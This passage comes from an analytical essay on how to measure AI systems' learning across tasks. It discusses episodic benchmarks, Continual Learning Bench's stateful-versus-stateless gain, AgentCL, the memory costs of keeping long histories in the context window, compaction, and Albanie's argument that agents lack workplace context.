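Learning within a task also doesn't guarantee that the system retains anything afterward. A system might spend a month on a client's accounts, keep everything it needs in a very long context window, and do excellent work. If the harness then clears the window, the system starts the next month's accounts without anything it learned. A competing system might do slightly worse work in the first month but save good notes. An episodic test with month-long tasks would rank the first system higher, just as it would rank C above B.

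### One grade for a long task

If a single task lasted ten months or more, there would be no reset between tasks to erase what the system learned. But a single final grade still wouldn't measure that learning, because it can't separate the skill the system started with from the skill it gained during the task.

Suppose a tester turns the first 21 jobs into one long project, lets B and C keep everything they learn, and counts the successful jobs at the end. Both systems complete 14.7 jobs on average, so the tester couldn't tell from the total that B started worse and ended better. On the next job, B's chance of success would be 81 per cent, while C's would still be 70 per cent.

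Pass/fail scoring hides even more of the learning. Kwa and colleagues marked every task as a success or a failure, and when a task had a finer score, they converted it using a threshold meant to represent human performance. On a five-day task marked this way, a system that struggled until Wednesday and then did excellent work would get the same mark as one that was competent from the start. ARC-AGI-3 largely avoids this problem because its games are unfamiliar to everyone, so little of a player's success can come from already knowing the rules. A test of professional work can't easily do the same, because employers want an assistant that already knows how to read a balance sheet.

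Scoring each day separately would help, but scores might rise only because Thursday's work was easier than Monday's. The tester would need some way to rule that out.

Very long tasks are also expensive to build and time, so there tend to be few of them and the estimates are imprecise. Lee reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, before it added the longer tasks, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Using year-long tasks to capture a year of learning would make these problems much worse.

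### What a reset score leaves undetermined

Statisticians say that data identify a quantity if two different values of it could not have produced the same pattern of data. By that standard, the scores of an episodic test do not identify carried-over learning. Adding tasks doesn't help, because it only reduces the part of the score that is due to chance, so the scores of A and B tend to move closer together.

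Systems with high episodic scores could still be the better learners, because the abilities that help on the first day of a job, such as tracing a failure to its cause or following a long set of instructions, are probably also useful for learning from last month's work. Episodic scores might therefore correlate quite well with learning across different models, but showing this would require measuring learning separately. The correlation would be least useful for comparing two harnesses around the same model. If one harness has a good memory and the other has none, but they work alike within a task, they will tie on an episodic test however strong the correlation is across models.

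Resetting hides learning only because the tester always restores the system to its state from before the first job. A tester could instead save the system's state after forty jobs for a client, start every test task from that saved state, and compare the results with those of a fresh copy. The tasks would have to resemble the client's work, because forty months of doing the client's accounts won't help with a puzzle about coloured cells. For the same reason, keeping the memory between METR's existing tasks wouldn't be enough. Those tasks were never meant to have much in common, so even an excellent learner might find little in one that was useful in the next.

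## Measuring gain by running a system with and without its past

A test of on-the-job learning needs related tasks and a way to separate what a system learned from what it could already do. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tries to provide both by running each system through a sequence of related tasks under two conditions. In the stateful run, the system keeps what it picks up from earlier tasks. In the stateless run, the benchmark wipes the system's state before every task. The gain is the stateful score minus the stateless score. Because the same system does the same tasks both times, neither its starting ability nor the difficulty of the tasks should account for the difference.

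### Six jobs with something to discover

The benchmark has six sequences, with 301 tasks between them.

| Sequence | Tasks | What a learner can discover | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database Exploration | 40 questions | How the tables, codes and units work | The database changes after question 20 |
| Codebase Adaptation | 19 bug fixes | Where the code and tests are, and how to run them | A different project from the tenth fix on |
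| Blind Spectrum Monitoring | 90 radio scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | More channels become visible in stages |
| Cohort Studies | 20 sets of patient data | Which traits predict survival in an invented disease | Five studies, each with its own column names and biases |
| Exploitable Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's fixed habits | Four changes of opponent, two of them back to an earlier one |
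| Sales Prediction | 12 yearly forecasts | How demand grows for each kind of furniture in each city | A different shop's data each year, plus irrelevant columns |

The database migration and a new poker opponent are drift in the strict sense, because they make earlier lessons wrong. In the radio, patient and sales sequences, the underlying facts stay the same and only the system's view of them changes.

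Parth Asawa, the Berkeley PhD student who leads the project, gave a talk about it in August 2026 (Snorkel AI, *Continual Learning Bench*, 2026). He said people most often asked him why he couldn't just string together problems from an existing test. Those problems, like METR's tasks, are meant to be independent, so Asawa and his colleagues built new sequences. They accepted a sequence only if a newcomer would do badly at first, the tasks shared a structure that general training couldn't reveal, and the early tasks gave evidence the system could use later.

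Two authors checked each sequence against these criteria. Two or three specialists in the field then judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early tasks would help with later ones, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. Each specialist spent about two hours per round of review. This is more care than most AI tests get, but the claim that the sequences are learnable still rests on judgement. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the page with the leaderboard, mentions work on human baselines for some of the sequences. Until those exist, nobody knows how much a competent analyst would gain on the same forty questions.

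### Forty questions about one database

The database sequence imitates a data engineer's first weeks at a company. The system gets forty questions in plain English about a large collection of Amazon product reviews, such as how many verified purchases there are in electronics. It can send up to 15 exploratory queries per question before it answers. It has no guide to the database, which is awkwardly laid out, as real ones often are, with column names like "vrf" and "prc". Electronics prices are in whole cents, while other prices are in dollars. One column gives an out-of-date average rating, and only for some of the office products.

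A wrong answer earns nothing. A correct answer earns:

r = 1 − (exploratory queries used / 15)

Suppose a system already knows which table contains the electronics reviews and that "vrf" marks a verified purchase. It can answer the question above with one query, for a reward of 14/15, or about 0.93. A system that has to find this out first might need three queries and earn 0.80, so the gain on that question is 0.13. Larger gains come from questions that the stateless system gets wrong. Asawa and colleagues found that without memory the reward often fell to zero, and that much of the gain came from avoiding these zeros. The best performer, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged about 0.21 per question without its past and 0.55 with it.

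After question 20, the database changes. Electronics gets a new price column, but the old column stays and still holds the old prices. Reviews of musical instruments now have separate columns for year and month, and 30 per cent of the original timestamps are blank. One table loses some of its rows and gets "_legacy" added to its name, and a new table replaces it. Some of the old queries therefore still run but return wrong numbers. According to Asawa's talk, the testers tell the system that a migration has happened, and it gets feedback when an answer is wrong. It has to work out for itself which of its old facts still hold.

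### Gain and normalised gain

For task t, the gain is the stateful reward minus the stateless reward:

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

The six sequences use different units, from query counts to poker winnings, so these gains can't simply be averaged. A system that starts near the top also has less room to improve. Asawa and colleagues deal with both problems by dividing the average gain by the room that was left:

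normalised gain = (S − L) / (M − L)

S is the average stateful reward, L the average stateless reward, and M the maximum for that sequence. The idea comes from research on physics teaching, where classes also start at different levels.

In an invented example, two systems run on a sequence with a maximum score of 0.90. The first scores 0.40 without its past and 0.55 with it, a gain of 0.15 out of a possible 0.50, or 30 per cent. The second goes from 0.70 to 0.75, a gain of 0.05 out of a possible 0.20, or 25 per cent. The second system performs better but learned less, by both raw and normalised gain. A small change in score could reverse the normalised ranking, though. If the second system had reached 0.77, its normalised gain would be 35 per cent and it would count as the better learner, even though its score rose by less than half as much as the first system's.

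Normalised gain also depends on the choice of M, which Asawa and colleagues set very high. A perfect database score requires forty correct answers with no queries. A perfect bug-fixing score requires fixing each bug in a single step. In poker, the maximum comes from an expert player who knows each opponent's strategy from the first hand, which no learner could. A system with a normalised gain of 25 per cent must therefore have learned more than a quarter of what it could have learned, though how much more is unknown.

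Asawa and colleagues also report a normalised reward, which measures how well a system did overall. It uses the same formula, except that L is always the stateless score of one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Zero means a system with its whole past available did no better than GPT-5.4 did without any past.

### What twelve systems gained

"Full history" in this table means everything from earlier tasks stays in the context window until it no longer fits. The notepad holds notes that the model rewrites as it works. Mem0 and ACE are memory tools that extract lessons automatically. Claude Code and Codex are commercial programming assistants. The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals, and the cost is for one pass through all six sequences.

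| System | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Normalised reward (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | $49.6 |
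| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | $31.5 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 ± 4.7 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | $27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | −0.2 ± 3.4 | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | −5.6 ± 4.1 | $15.2 |

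All twelve systems had a positive average gain, so they learned across tasks even though their weights were fixed. The best result came from keeping the full history in the context window. Spending more didn't reliably increase the gain. ACE cost eight times as much as Gemini 3 Flash with its full history and gained about half as much.

The top system's gain varied widely between the sequences that make up the average. Calculated from the paper's totals, its normalised gain was 71 per cent in sales forecasting, between 22 and 26 per cent in the database, radio and bug-fixing sequences, 7 per cent on the patient studies and 3 per cent in poker. Sales forecasting therefore accounts for nearly half of the headline figure, although that sequence contains only twelve forecasts.

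The radio sequence may be the cleanest comparison. Each scan shows only the transmitters active at that moment, and the system has to report every occupied channel, including those it saw earlier that are now silent. Without their past, all twelve systems scored almost exactly the same, about 19.8 points out of 90, so nearly all the differences in the stateful run came from how they used earlier scans. The same model, GPT-5.4, reached 46.2 with its full history and 19.8 with ACE, so that difference came from how each system handled its past.

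### Where the systems learned nothing or got worse

On the patient studies, seven of the twelve systems did worse with their past than without it. The task is to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, many of which the current study doesn't cover, so the system has to combine evidence from several studies. By the fifteenth dataset, one system had seen the variables it needed in earlier datasets. But it decided that the definitions of 28 groups must belong to some other study, gave all 28 the same estimate, and scored almost nothing.

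Asawa and colleagues treat the patient studies as learnable because experts judged them to be. But this sequence gives the system no score between datasets, so a system that combines the evidence badly gets no signal that it has done so. That fits poorly with their own requirement for feedback, and Asawa said in his talk that it's hard to expect learning without feedback. I would be cautious about treating failure on this sequence as evidence of a general inability to learn until a person has succeeded at it.

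Poker gives plenty of feedback, yet five of the twelve systems did worse with their past than without it. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad fell the most, winning about 2.6 big blinds (the larger of the game's two compulsory bets) per hand without notes from earlier hands and just under 1.0 with them. A few good notes should help a lot, since the opponents follow fixed rules and one of them calls every bet, but advice for beating one opponent can hurt play against the next.

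Asawa and colleagues often saw systems hold on to early beliefs after feedback had shown they were wrong. In his talk, Asawa suggested that a model may become confident in something it has written to a file and find it harder to revise. He offered this as intuition and called the question open.

One system made the opposite mistake in the sales sequence, letting its latest score outweigh several years of evidence about New York. It first concluded that it had overestimated demand there for a king-size bed frame, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After its score fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, the next year it forecast 321, rising to 580 within four years.

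### Keeping old lessons and taking in new ones

A system that clings to an old belief needs a different fix from one that overreacts to a new score, so a single gain figure is not much use to someone trying to fix a system. Continual learning researchers call the ability to keep useful lessons stability and the ability to take in new ones plasticity. Asawa and colleagues split normalised gain into a stability component and a plasticity component.

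They do this with the points where a sequence changes, such as the arrival of a new poker opponent. On the first task after a change, the system has had no feedback about the new conditions, so any gain must come from older lessons. They count this as retention. Gain on the remaining tasks in that stretch counts as adaptation. Each part is weighted by its share of the tasks, and together they add up to the total:

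normalised gain = retention part + adaptation part

Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the strongest retention but adapted less well. Claude Code and the systems with the full history got more of their gain from adaptation. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no retention, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions.

The adaptation part can also reflect older information, because a lesson from before the change can still help on the fifth task after it. The retention part rests on very little data. In the database sequence, the obvious change comes at question 21, so most of the evidence about what survived the migration would come from one question. The split is useful for looking for faults in a system, but it is too rough to rank systems that perform similarly.

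### Whether ordinary ability predicts learning

Measuring gain separately makes it possible to check whether better models are also better learners. Two pairs of models in the results seem to be counterexamples. Claude Opus 4.7 gained less than Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash, Google's cheaper model.

The intervals for Opus and Sonnet overlap. If their errors are independent, the gap of 5.9 points has a margin of error of about 5.5, which only just excludes zero. The Gemini gap is more convincing, at 10.2 points with a similar margin. But both margins are too small. Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with their past and only once without it, because the order of tasks can't matter when nothing carries over. A model can still do better or worse on a second attempt at the same task,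 though, and their intervals leave out this variation. If it were included, the Opus result could easily be chance.

Another problem with using these pairs is that a model that is generally the best in its family can still be worse at these particular jobs. Readers can check this from the paper's totals by averaging each model's stateless score, as a share of the maximum, across the six sequences.

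| Model with full history | Average stateless score | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29% | 20.1 ± 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 25.4 ± 3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23% | 16.4 ± 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 19.5 ± 4.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 6.2 ± 3.8 |

Opus and Gemini Pro did worse than the cheaper models in their families before any learning. The two models with the highest stateless scores also had the highest gains. Five models are far too few to establish that ability at the job and learning on it go together, but these results don't show strong performers failing to learn. The comparisons within each family suggest that a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it does the job or how much it learns from it.

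All of these models are now several generations old. In late November 2026 Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed the original twelve systems and none of Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's GPT-6 models. Some of its figures differed from the paper's. The leaderboard had Sonnet 4.6 with its full history tied with Claude Code at 24.1 per cent, and GPT-5.4's gain with the notepad at 15.6 per cent, twice the paper's figure.

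Other researchers have run the sequences on a slightly newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) reports average gains of 4.2 to 12.5 per cent for this model with four added memory methods. These gains are lower than Opus 4.7's, but none of the four methods is the full-history setup, and the procedure may also differ. *Routed Continual Learning* (2026), which mixes the sequences and makes them harder, warns that its results aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

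The best evidence on newer models comes from *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based board game. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has models play it ten times while taking notes. The score is the better result from the last two games, out of 21 objectives. In a comparison run, the same model plays only two games and has to do its best immediately. The difference between the two scores works much like gain, although the model can still learn a little during the short run.

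Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found little evidence of learning. By October, Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reported that Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra games in one setting, and that other leading models gained two to three. Epoch AI changed its scoring and instructions between the two, which may explain some of the improvement. But it also found that more capable models took better notes and gained more from practice, which again points to a link between ability and learning.

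Developers have published fewer useful results on this. monkfrom.earth's *Claude Fable 5*, a personal blog post about Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that the same memory helped Fable 5 three times as much as it helped Opus 4.8. The direction fits Epoch AI's results, but a gain three times as large could mean three points instead of one.

### What gain can get wrong

A system can have a large gain because its stateless score was very low. On the patient studies, Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad had the highest gain of all twelve systems, rising from −1.58 stateless to −0.78 stateful, but it also had the lowest stateful score. The same model in the full-history setup scored 0.58 even with its past wiped. The notepad setup may work badly when the notepad is empty, or that one stateless run may have been unlucky.

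Dividing by the available room reduces this problem, because a weak start also makes the denominator larger, but doesn't remove it. Asawa raised the objection in his talk and replied that nobody should reduce learning to a single number. He looks at gain together with reward and cost, which works for a reader who checks all three. Comparing every system built on a given model with the same stateless baseline would also help, because recovering from a poor harness's defects would then not count as gain.

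An incomplete reset can cause the opposite error and understate the gain. *SCLATE* (2026), a study of ten models with and without memory, found that one model used an ordinary tool to recover rules from earlier sessions even when it had no memory system. That model also had the highest score without memory. A higher score without memory means a smaller measured gain, so a model that recovers its past this way can look like a poor learner.

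Gain also combines every benefit of having a past. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), which compares tasks done in order with the same tasks done separately, acknowledges that the difference mixes the effects of retained context, feedback and stored skills. In the sales sequence, for example, the company deletes its old data each year. The stateless system sees one shop's sales for one year, while the stateful system can keep all the earlier files. Some of its 71 per cent gain must come from having more data. An employer would want the system to keep the files, but that isn't the same as the system getting better at forecasting.

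At the extreme, a system can store an answer and repeat it. The forty database questions limit this because none is an exact repeat, but a saved list of radio channels provides most of the answer to the next scan. Epoch AI had a related problem with its board game. GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped because it learned to exploit one card that bypasses much of the game's planning and travel. This was a real discovery, and the best human player had used the same card, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure how well models learned the whole game.

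### AgentCL's controlled sequences

A tester can tell reuse from other kinds of improvement by controlling what there is to reuse. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding, online research and language problems. In a "compositional stream", tasks are arranged so that parts of earlier solutions are useful later. For example, an early task might be to write a function that tidies up dates, and a later one might require tidy dates to sort customers by their last purchase. A "naive stream" doesn't guarantee that earlier solutions will be useful.

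If a memory system helps much more in the compositional stream than in the naive one, it is probably reusing earlier work. If it helps equally in both, the benefit may come from something else, such as getting used to the answer format. Shu and colleagues found that compositional streams separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than naive streams, which did little to separate them. A test with no planned overlap can therefore make several memory systems look equally useless even when some are better than others.

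A system could still paste in the stored date function without understanding it, so Shu and colleagues also test transfer with held-out problems, which the system hasn't met before. A stored solution to an old problem is of little use there, but a general lesson about checking date formats might help. Gains on held-out problems were often small, and memory sometimes made results worse. Much of what the systems kept seems to have been useful mainly for the work it came from. That is disappointing if the goal is general skill, but it matters less to an employer whose next job is similar to the last one.

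AgentCL doesn't solve the problem of the weak baseline, and a held-out score can't show how a system used its past during the sequence. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examines this using small machine-learning research projects as tasks. It measures separately how earlier projects affect the system's starting point, the ideas it explores and its final result. A system that reuses code from earlier projects should start ahead. If it has also become better at research, it should then choose better experiments too.

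## Keeping the full history in the context window

The system with the highest gain in *Continual Learning Bench* kept its full history in the context window. Its weights did not change between the first task and the last, so it improved by using the earlier text in its context.

### How a model learns from text in its window

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, count about 1.33 tokens to an English word. In each of its layers, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process the newest token, it compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far. The comparison gives each token a share of the attention:

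aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

Here d is the length of each key, and the shares aᵢ add up to one. The output is an average of the values vᵢ weighted by these shares, so the best-matching tokens count most. It feeds into the next layer and eventually affects which word the model writes.

Suppose the client's editor has written that "per cent" is two words. The model holds keys and values for that correction. Two reports later, when the draft reaches "sales rose by 12", the query at that point matches the correction's keys, and the correction's values make "per cent" more likely than "%". A real model does this through many matches across many layers, but the weights that produce the queries, keys and values stay the same throughout.

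The model stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. This store, called the key-value cache, is the main reason long histories need so much memory.

### How much memory six months would need

Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer (parallel sets of keys and values), 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number. Each token needs

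2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 0.33 megabytes. The first 2 is there because every token has both a key and a value. A million tokens need about 330 gigabytes. Open models of this shape have roughly 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at the same precision, so the history would need more than twice as much memory as the model.

Optimists ask why, if employees take six months to become worth their cost, those six months can't fit into the context window (Dwarkesh Podcast). Suppose an employee takes in about 30,000 words a day from an hour of reading and a bit under two hours of conversation. That is 40,000 tokens a day, or 5 million over 125 working days. OpenAI's developer documentation for *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. At this rate, the window would be full after 23 working days. The estimate leaves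 out everything the employee sees on a screen, and video fills a window much faster than text.

Designers have several ways to shrink the cache. The 8 key-value heads are already one of them, since a model with 64 attention heads could have 64 separate sets of keys and values, and sharing them cuts the memory by a factor of eight. Another is to let most layers attend only to recent text. Step 3.7 Flash, one of the models that Belcak and colleagues ran, has three layers that attend to the last 512 tokens for every one that attends to everything. A provider can also store each number in one byte instead of two, with some loss of precision. Applied to the example model, these give:

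| Design | 1 million tokens | Six months (5 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 key-value heads, every layer attends to everything | 2.6 TB | 13 TB |
| 8 key-value heads, every layer attends to everything | 330 GB | 1.6 TB |
| The same, but only one layer in four attends to everything | 82 GB | 410 GB |
| The same again, with 1 byte per number | 41 GB | 205 GB |

So with good design, a few large processors can handle six months of one employee's text history. But every row still grows in proportion to the time worked. Researchers have repeatedly proposed models whose resource use doesn't grow with the history, though Belcak and colleagues note that no popular model uses such a design throughout.

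### What it costs to keep using a long history

A long history takes up memory and also makes each generated token more expensive, because the model has to read from the cache for every token it writes. Belcak and colleagues measured how fast three open models generate text on rented processors and converted the speeds into prices. Increasing the window from 16,000 to 256,000 tokens multiplied the cost of a generated token by 3.6 for GLM 5.2, 5.6 for Kimi K2.6, and 7 for Qwen 3 Coder Next. The Qwen model had the steepest rise even though three quarters of its layers use a cheaper kind of attention. Perhaps the rest of that model is so cheap to run that the history makes up more of the total cost.

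Agents also work in steps, and the model processes the whole history at each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, then after 900 steps the history is 900,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 900,000, or about 405 million tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 per million when the provider can reuse a cached history. Processing 405 million tokens would cost $3,240 at the full price and $81 at the cached price. Doubling the number of steps would roughly quadruple either cost.

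Real agents show the same pattern. In *The Endless Exam* (2026), a test built on mathematical constructions, Claude Opus 5.5 read at least 157 million tokens over 69 evaluations, 150 million of them from the cache, and wrote about 1.7 million.

### What happens when the window fills

The usual remedy is compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of the history. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary and the developer can keep the last few turns word for word. Anthropic recommends a small active context even when there is room for more, because response quality falls as a conversation grows. OpenAI offers a version that starts when the context reaches a set number of tokens and returns an encrypted item, so a user can't directly check which of the editor's corrections survived. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a blunter method,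 which deletes old tool results by rule instead of summarizing them.

Every summary leaves out some information. Belcak and colleagues imagine an agent with a tool that tosses coins. If its summaries have a fixed maximum length, it must eventually lose some of the results, and it will fail when asked for one of them. In practice, a summary is more likely to lose a reason, as Patel found with his optimisation. OpenAI acknowledges in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that each compaction can drop the reason a fix failed. With Astra, OpenAI's programming assistant Codex can therefore keep running notes and search its earlier context windows.

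Still, compaction does little harm on current tests. Belcak and colleagues compared full histories with frequent compaction on six sets of long tasks, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Compaction changed scores by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points. In an extreme version, they discarded the conversation after every action and kept only a short description of the current state. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2 per cent this way and 70.0 per cent with its full history. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.0 points lower there and 3.3 points lower on a set of command-line tasks.

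This is good evidence that an agent can finish a task without rereading every step, but weaker evidence that it can do a job that way. Many of the tasks were short. On SWE-bench Verified, the typical GPT-5.6 Sol history peaked at 18,000 tokens with nothing removed. The harness also repeated the original task after each compaction, so each summary served a task that was already known. On a job, an assistant would have to summarize this month's work for a client before receiving next month's request.

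Automatic compaction can also make it unclear what a long-context test has measured. *RealCompanion* (2026) asks models to describe people from their real chat histories. One history was about 597,000 tokens long when sent to GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 33 Claude Opus 5.5 agents assigned to that history, 27 answered from an automatic summary of 17,000 to 38,000 tokens.

### How well models use very long contexts

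A million-token context window is of little use if the model can't find information in it. One test hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks the model for a particular one. R&D World reports that in November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 77 per cent on this test at 128,000 tokens and 26.3 per cent at a million. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent between 512,000 and a million, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 73.8. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, suggested that OpenAI may have overcome one of the field's continuing difficulties.

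Keeping the full history in the context window seems to work for finding an item, but work on a project also requires combining facts from different places, and the published results for that are worse. One test, GraphWalks, fills the window with a list of connections between points. Agentpedia reports Anthropic's June 2026 figures for Claude Mythos 5. The model scored 97.5 at a million tokens when it had to name the points that lead directly to a given one. When it had to follow connections outward step by step, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. In the second task, missing a connection early on also means missing everything beyond it.

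Models struggle to add up many small facts even at much shorter lengths. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) found that GPT-5.4's performance on such a test began to fall above about 40,000 tokens, or one day in the estimate above. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 11 models lost an average of 23.9 percentage points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, and their ability to combine evidence across documents declined more steeply than other skills. Question complexity also matters. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that leading models did well on several baseline tasks of 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores collapsed when the questions became more complicated.

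The most relevant comparison for on-the-job learning is in *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 26 models at eight lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. It scored each ability separately, averaging over lengths with more weight on the long ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for retrieving particular items was 85 over lengths up to 128,000 tokens but 50 over lengths up to a million. Its score for in-context learning, where the model labels a new example after seeing a large block of labelled ones, was still 98 over the full range. GPT-5.2 showed almost the same pattern, but some of its drop could be an artefact because *ATLAS* cut the middle out of any text that exceeded a model's window.

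A likely explanation is that hundreds of labelled examples repeat the same information, so it hardly matters if the model overlooks a few. For the same reason, the model should still pick up an editor's preference from a long history if it shows up in every corrected draft. A remark the editor made only once, in the second week, is more like the hidden item, so the model is more likely to miss it.

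Most of the discouraging results come from models that are several generations old. OpenAI's long-context figures for Astra cover only the finding test, so they don't show how far the ability to combine facts has caught up. The best scores for finding went from poor to nearly perfect in under a year, so it would be rash to assume the remaining gap is permanent. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who thinks long contexts may be enough for much of this learning, suggested to Patel that models may get worse at long lengths because developers train them at shorter ones. If so, more training on long material should help.

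### Albanie's argument

Even if models learn to use everything in the context window, someone still has to put the right information there. Samuel Albanie, an AI researcher, argued in a comment on METR's time-horizon paper that this information is the main thing agents lack. He took the gap between METR's contractors and maintainers as roughly tenfold and attributed most of it to onboarding, the time the maintainers had already spent learning the project. A model can read far faster than a new employee, but agents usually can't see the chat threads, emails, plans, meeting transcripts and old terminal sessions that the employee can. Albanie calls this unused information a "context overhang". He expects that once companies supply it, agents will gain most of the benefit that people get from onboarding, and perhaps more.

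He predicted that measured time horizons would therefore rise sharply and then more smoothly. A prediction market on the next doubling, linked from the same discussion, resolved to yes after METR tested OpenAI's o3. This fits his forecast but leaves his explanation untested. METR's ordinary tasks need little context by design, so o3's improvement on them can't have come from reading a company's emails.

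His argument is easiest to check by taking things that experienced workers know and asking where a model could read them.

| What the worker knows | What record there might be |
|---|---|
| How the team fixed similar bugs | Code history and issue discussions, often nearly complete |
| That the client's board rarely reads past page one | A comment on one old draft |
| Whether the manager wants a quick patch or a thorough repair | A chat message, or only a conversation |
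| Why the team abandoned an earlier design | Meeting notes, if anyone took them |
| How a particular anaesthetist works | Almost nothing |

Albanie's case is strongest for software, where work leaves written records, so a model could learn much of what METR's maintainers knew from the repository. The support company's assistant also supports his case because its developer trained it on written chats, although that training stored the lessons in the weights rather than in the context window. His case is weakest for the surgeons in Pennsylvania, because hardly anyone writes down how an operating team works together. Albanie himself quotes METR's observation that the context behind most engineering work "may not be easy to compactly describe".

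Companies can add to this record by transcribing meetings or asking people to explain their decisions. Albanie expects them to do so for economic reasons, despite the security risks. But some of what a worker knows comes only from trying something and seeing it fail, so nobody could show it to her replacement on the first day. An agent could gain this knowledge only by doing the work itself and keeping the results.

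Volume is also a problem. As an example of superhuman onboarding, Albanie imagines a model with intimate knowledge of 10,000 emails and 100,000 chat threads, among other things. At 200 words an email and 100 words a thread, these alone come to 16 million tokens, or 17 times Astra's maximum input, so the agent would have to search them and load a selection. This may lose little, since in *XL-DocBench* (2026), a test on very long documents, the best system that searched for relevant pages beat models with million-token windows that read in a single pass. Chat threads aren't easy for models to understand, either. *LongSocialBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7's understanding of entire online discussions, and the model averaged 60 per cent, or 67 with step-by-step reasoning.

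### Old mistakes and separate sessions

Even a history that fits in the window can mislead the model. Attention weights add up to one, so new text competes with earlier text for attention, and a newer instruction can draw attention away from an older one. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent partway through a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. It says Astra handles such messages better. Compaction can further favor recent instructions when it keeps the latest turns in full but reduces the first month to a paragraph.

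Early mistakes cause the opposite problem, because they stay in the history. Suppose the assistant decides in week one that the client's financial year starts in January, and the editor corrects it in week three. The history now contains both the wrong date and the right one, along with two weeks of work based on the wrong one. Deleting the mistake is expensive because the keys and values of all the later text depend on it, so the model would have to compute them again. For a million tokens of later text, this costs $8 at Fable 5.2's prices, compared with $0.20 to read them from the cache. A summary could drop the wrong date cheaply, but it could also keep the date and drop the evidence against it. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as more willing than earlier models to question conclusions it has inherited, but gives no figure.

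The history also belongs to one session. If the assistant drafts a report in one window and a press release in another, the editor's correction to the report does not affect the press release. A developer can copy the history into many new sessions fairly cheaply, since the provider can reuse the cache, but it is harder to combine the different things each session learns afterward. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are separate model sessions working on parts of a task. If a thousand subagents each produced 40,000 tokens of history in a day, their combined history would fill about 40 windows. Something has to select the few lessons worth passing on and store them where other sessions can read them. Anthropic provides a memory tool for this, which saves files outside the window.

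## Saving notes and skills in an external memory

Saving a lesson in a file takes far less compute than keeping the whole history in the context window, but the assistant has to decide what to save before anyone knows what will be useful next month.

### From one correction to a saved lesson

For example, the editor commented that the recommendation belongs at the top because the board rarely reads past page one. Several things have to go right before that comment improves the next report.

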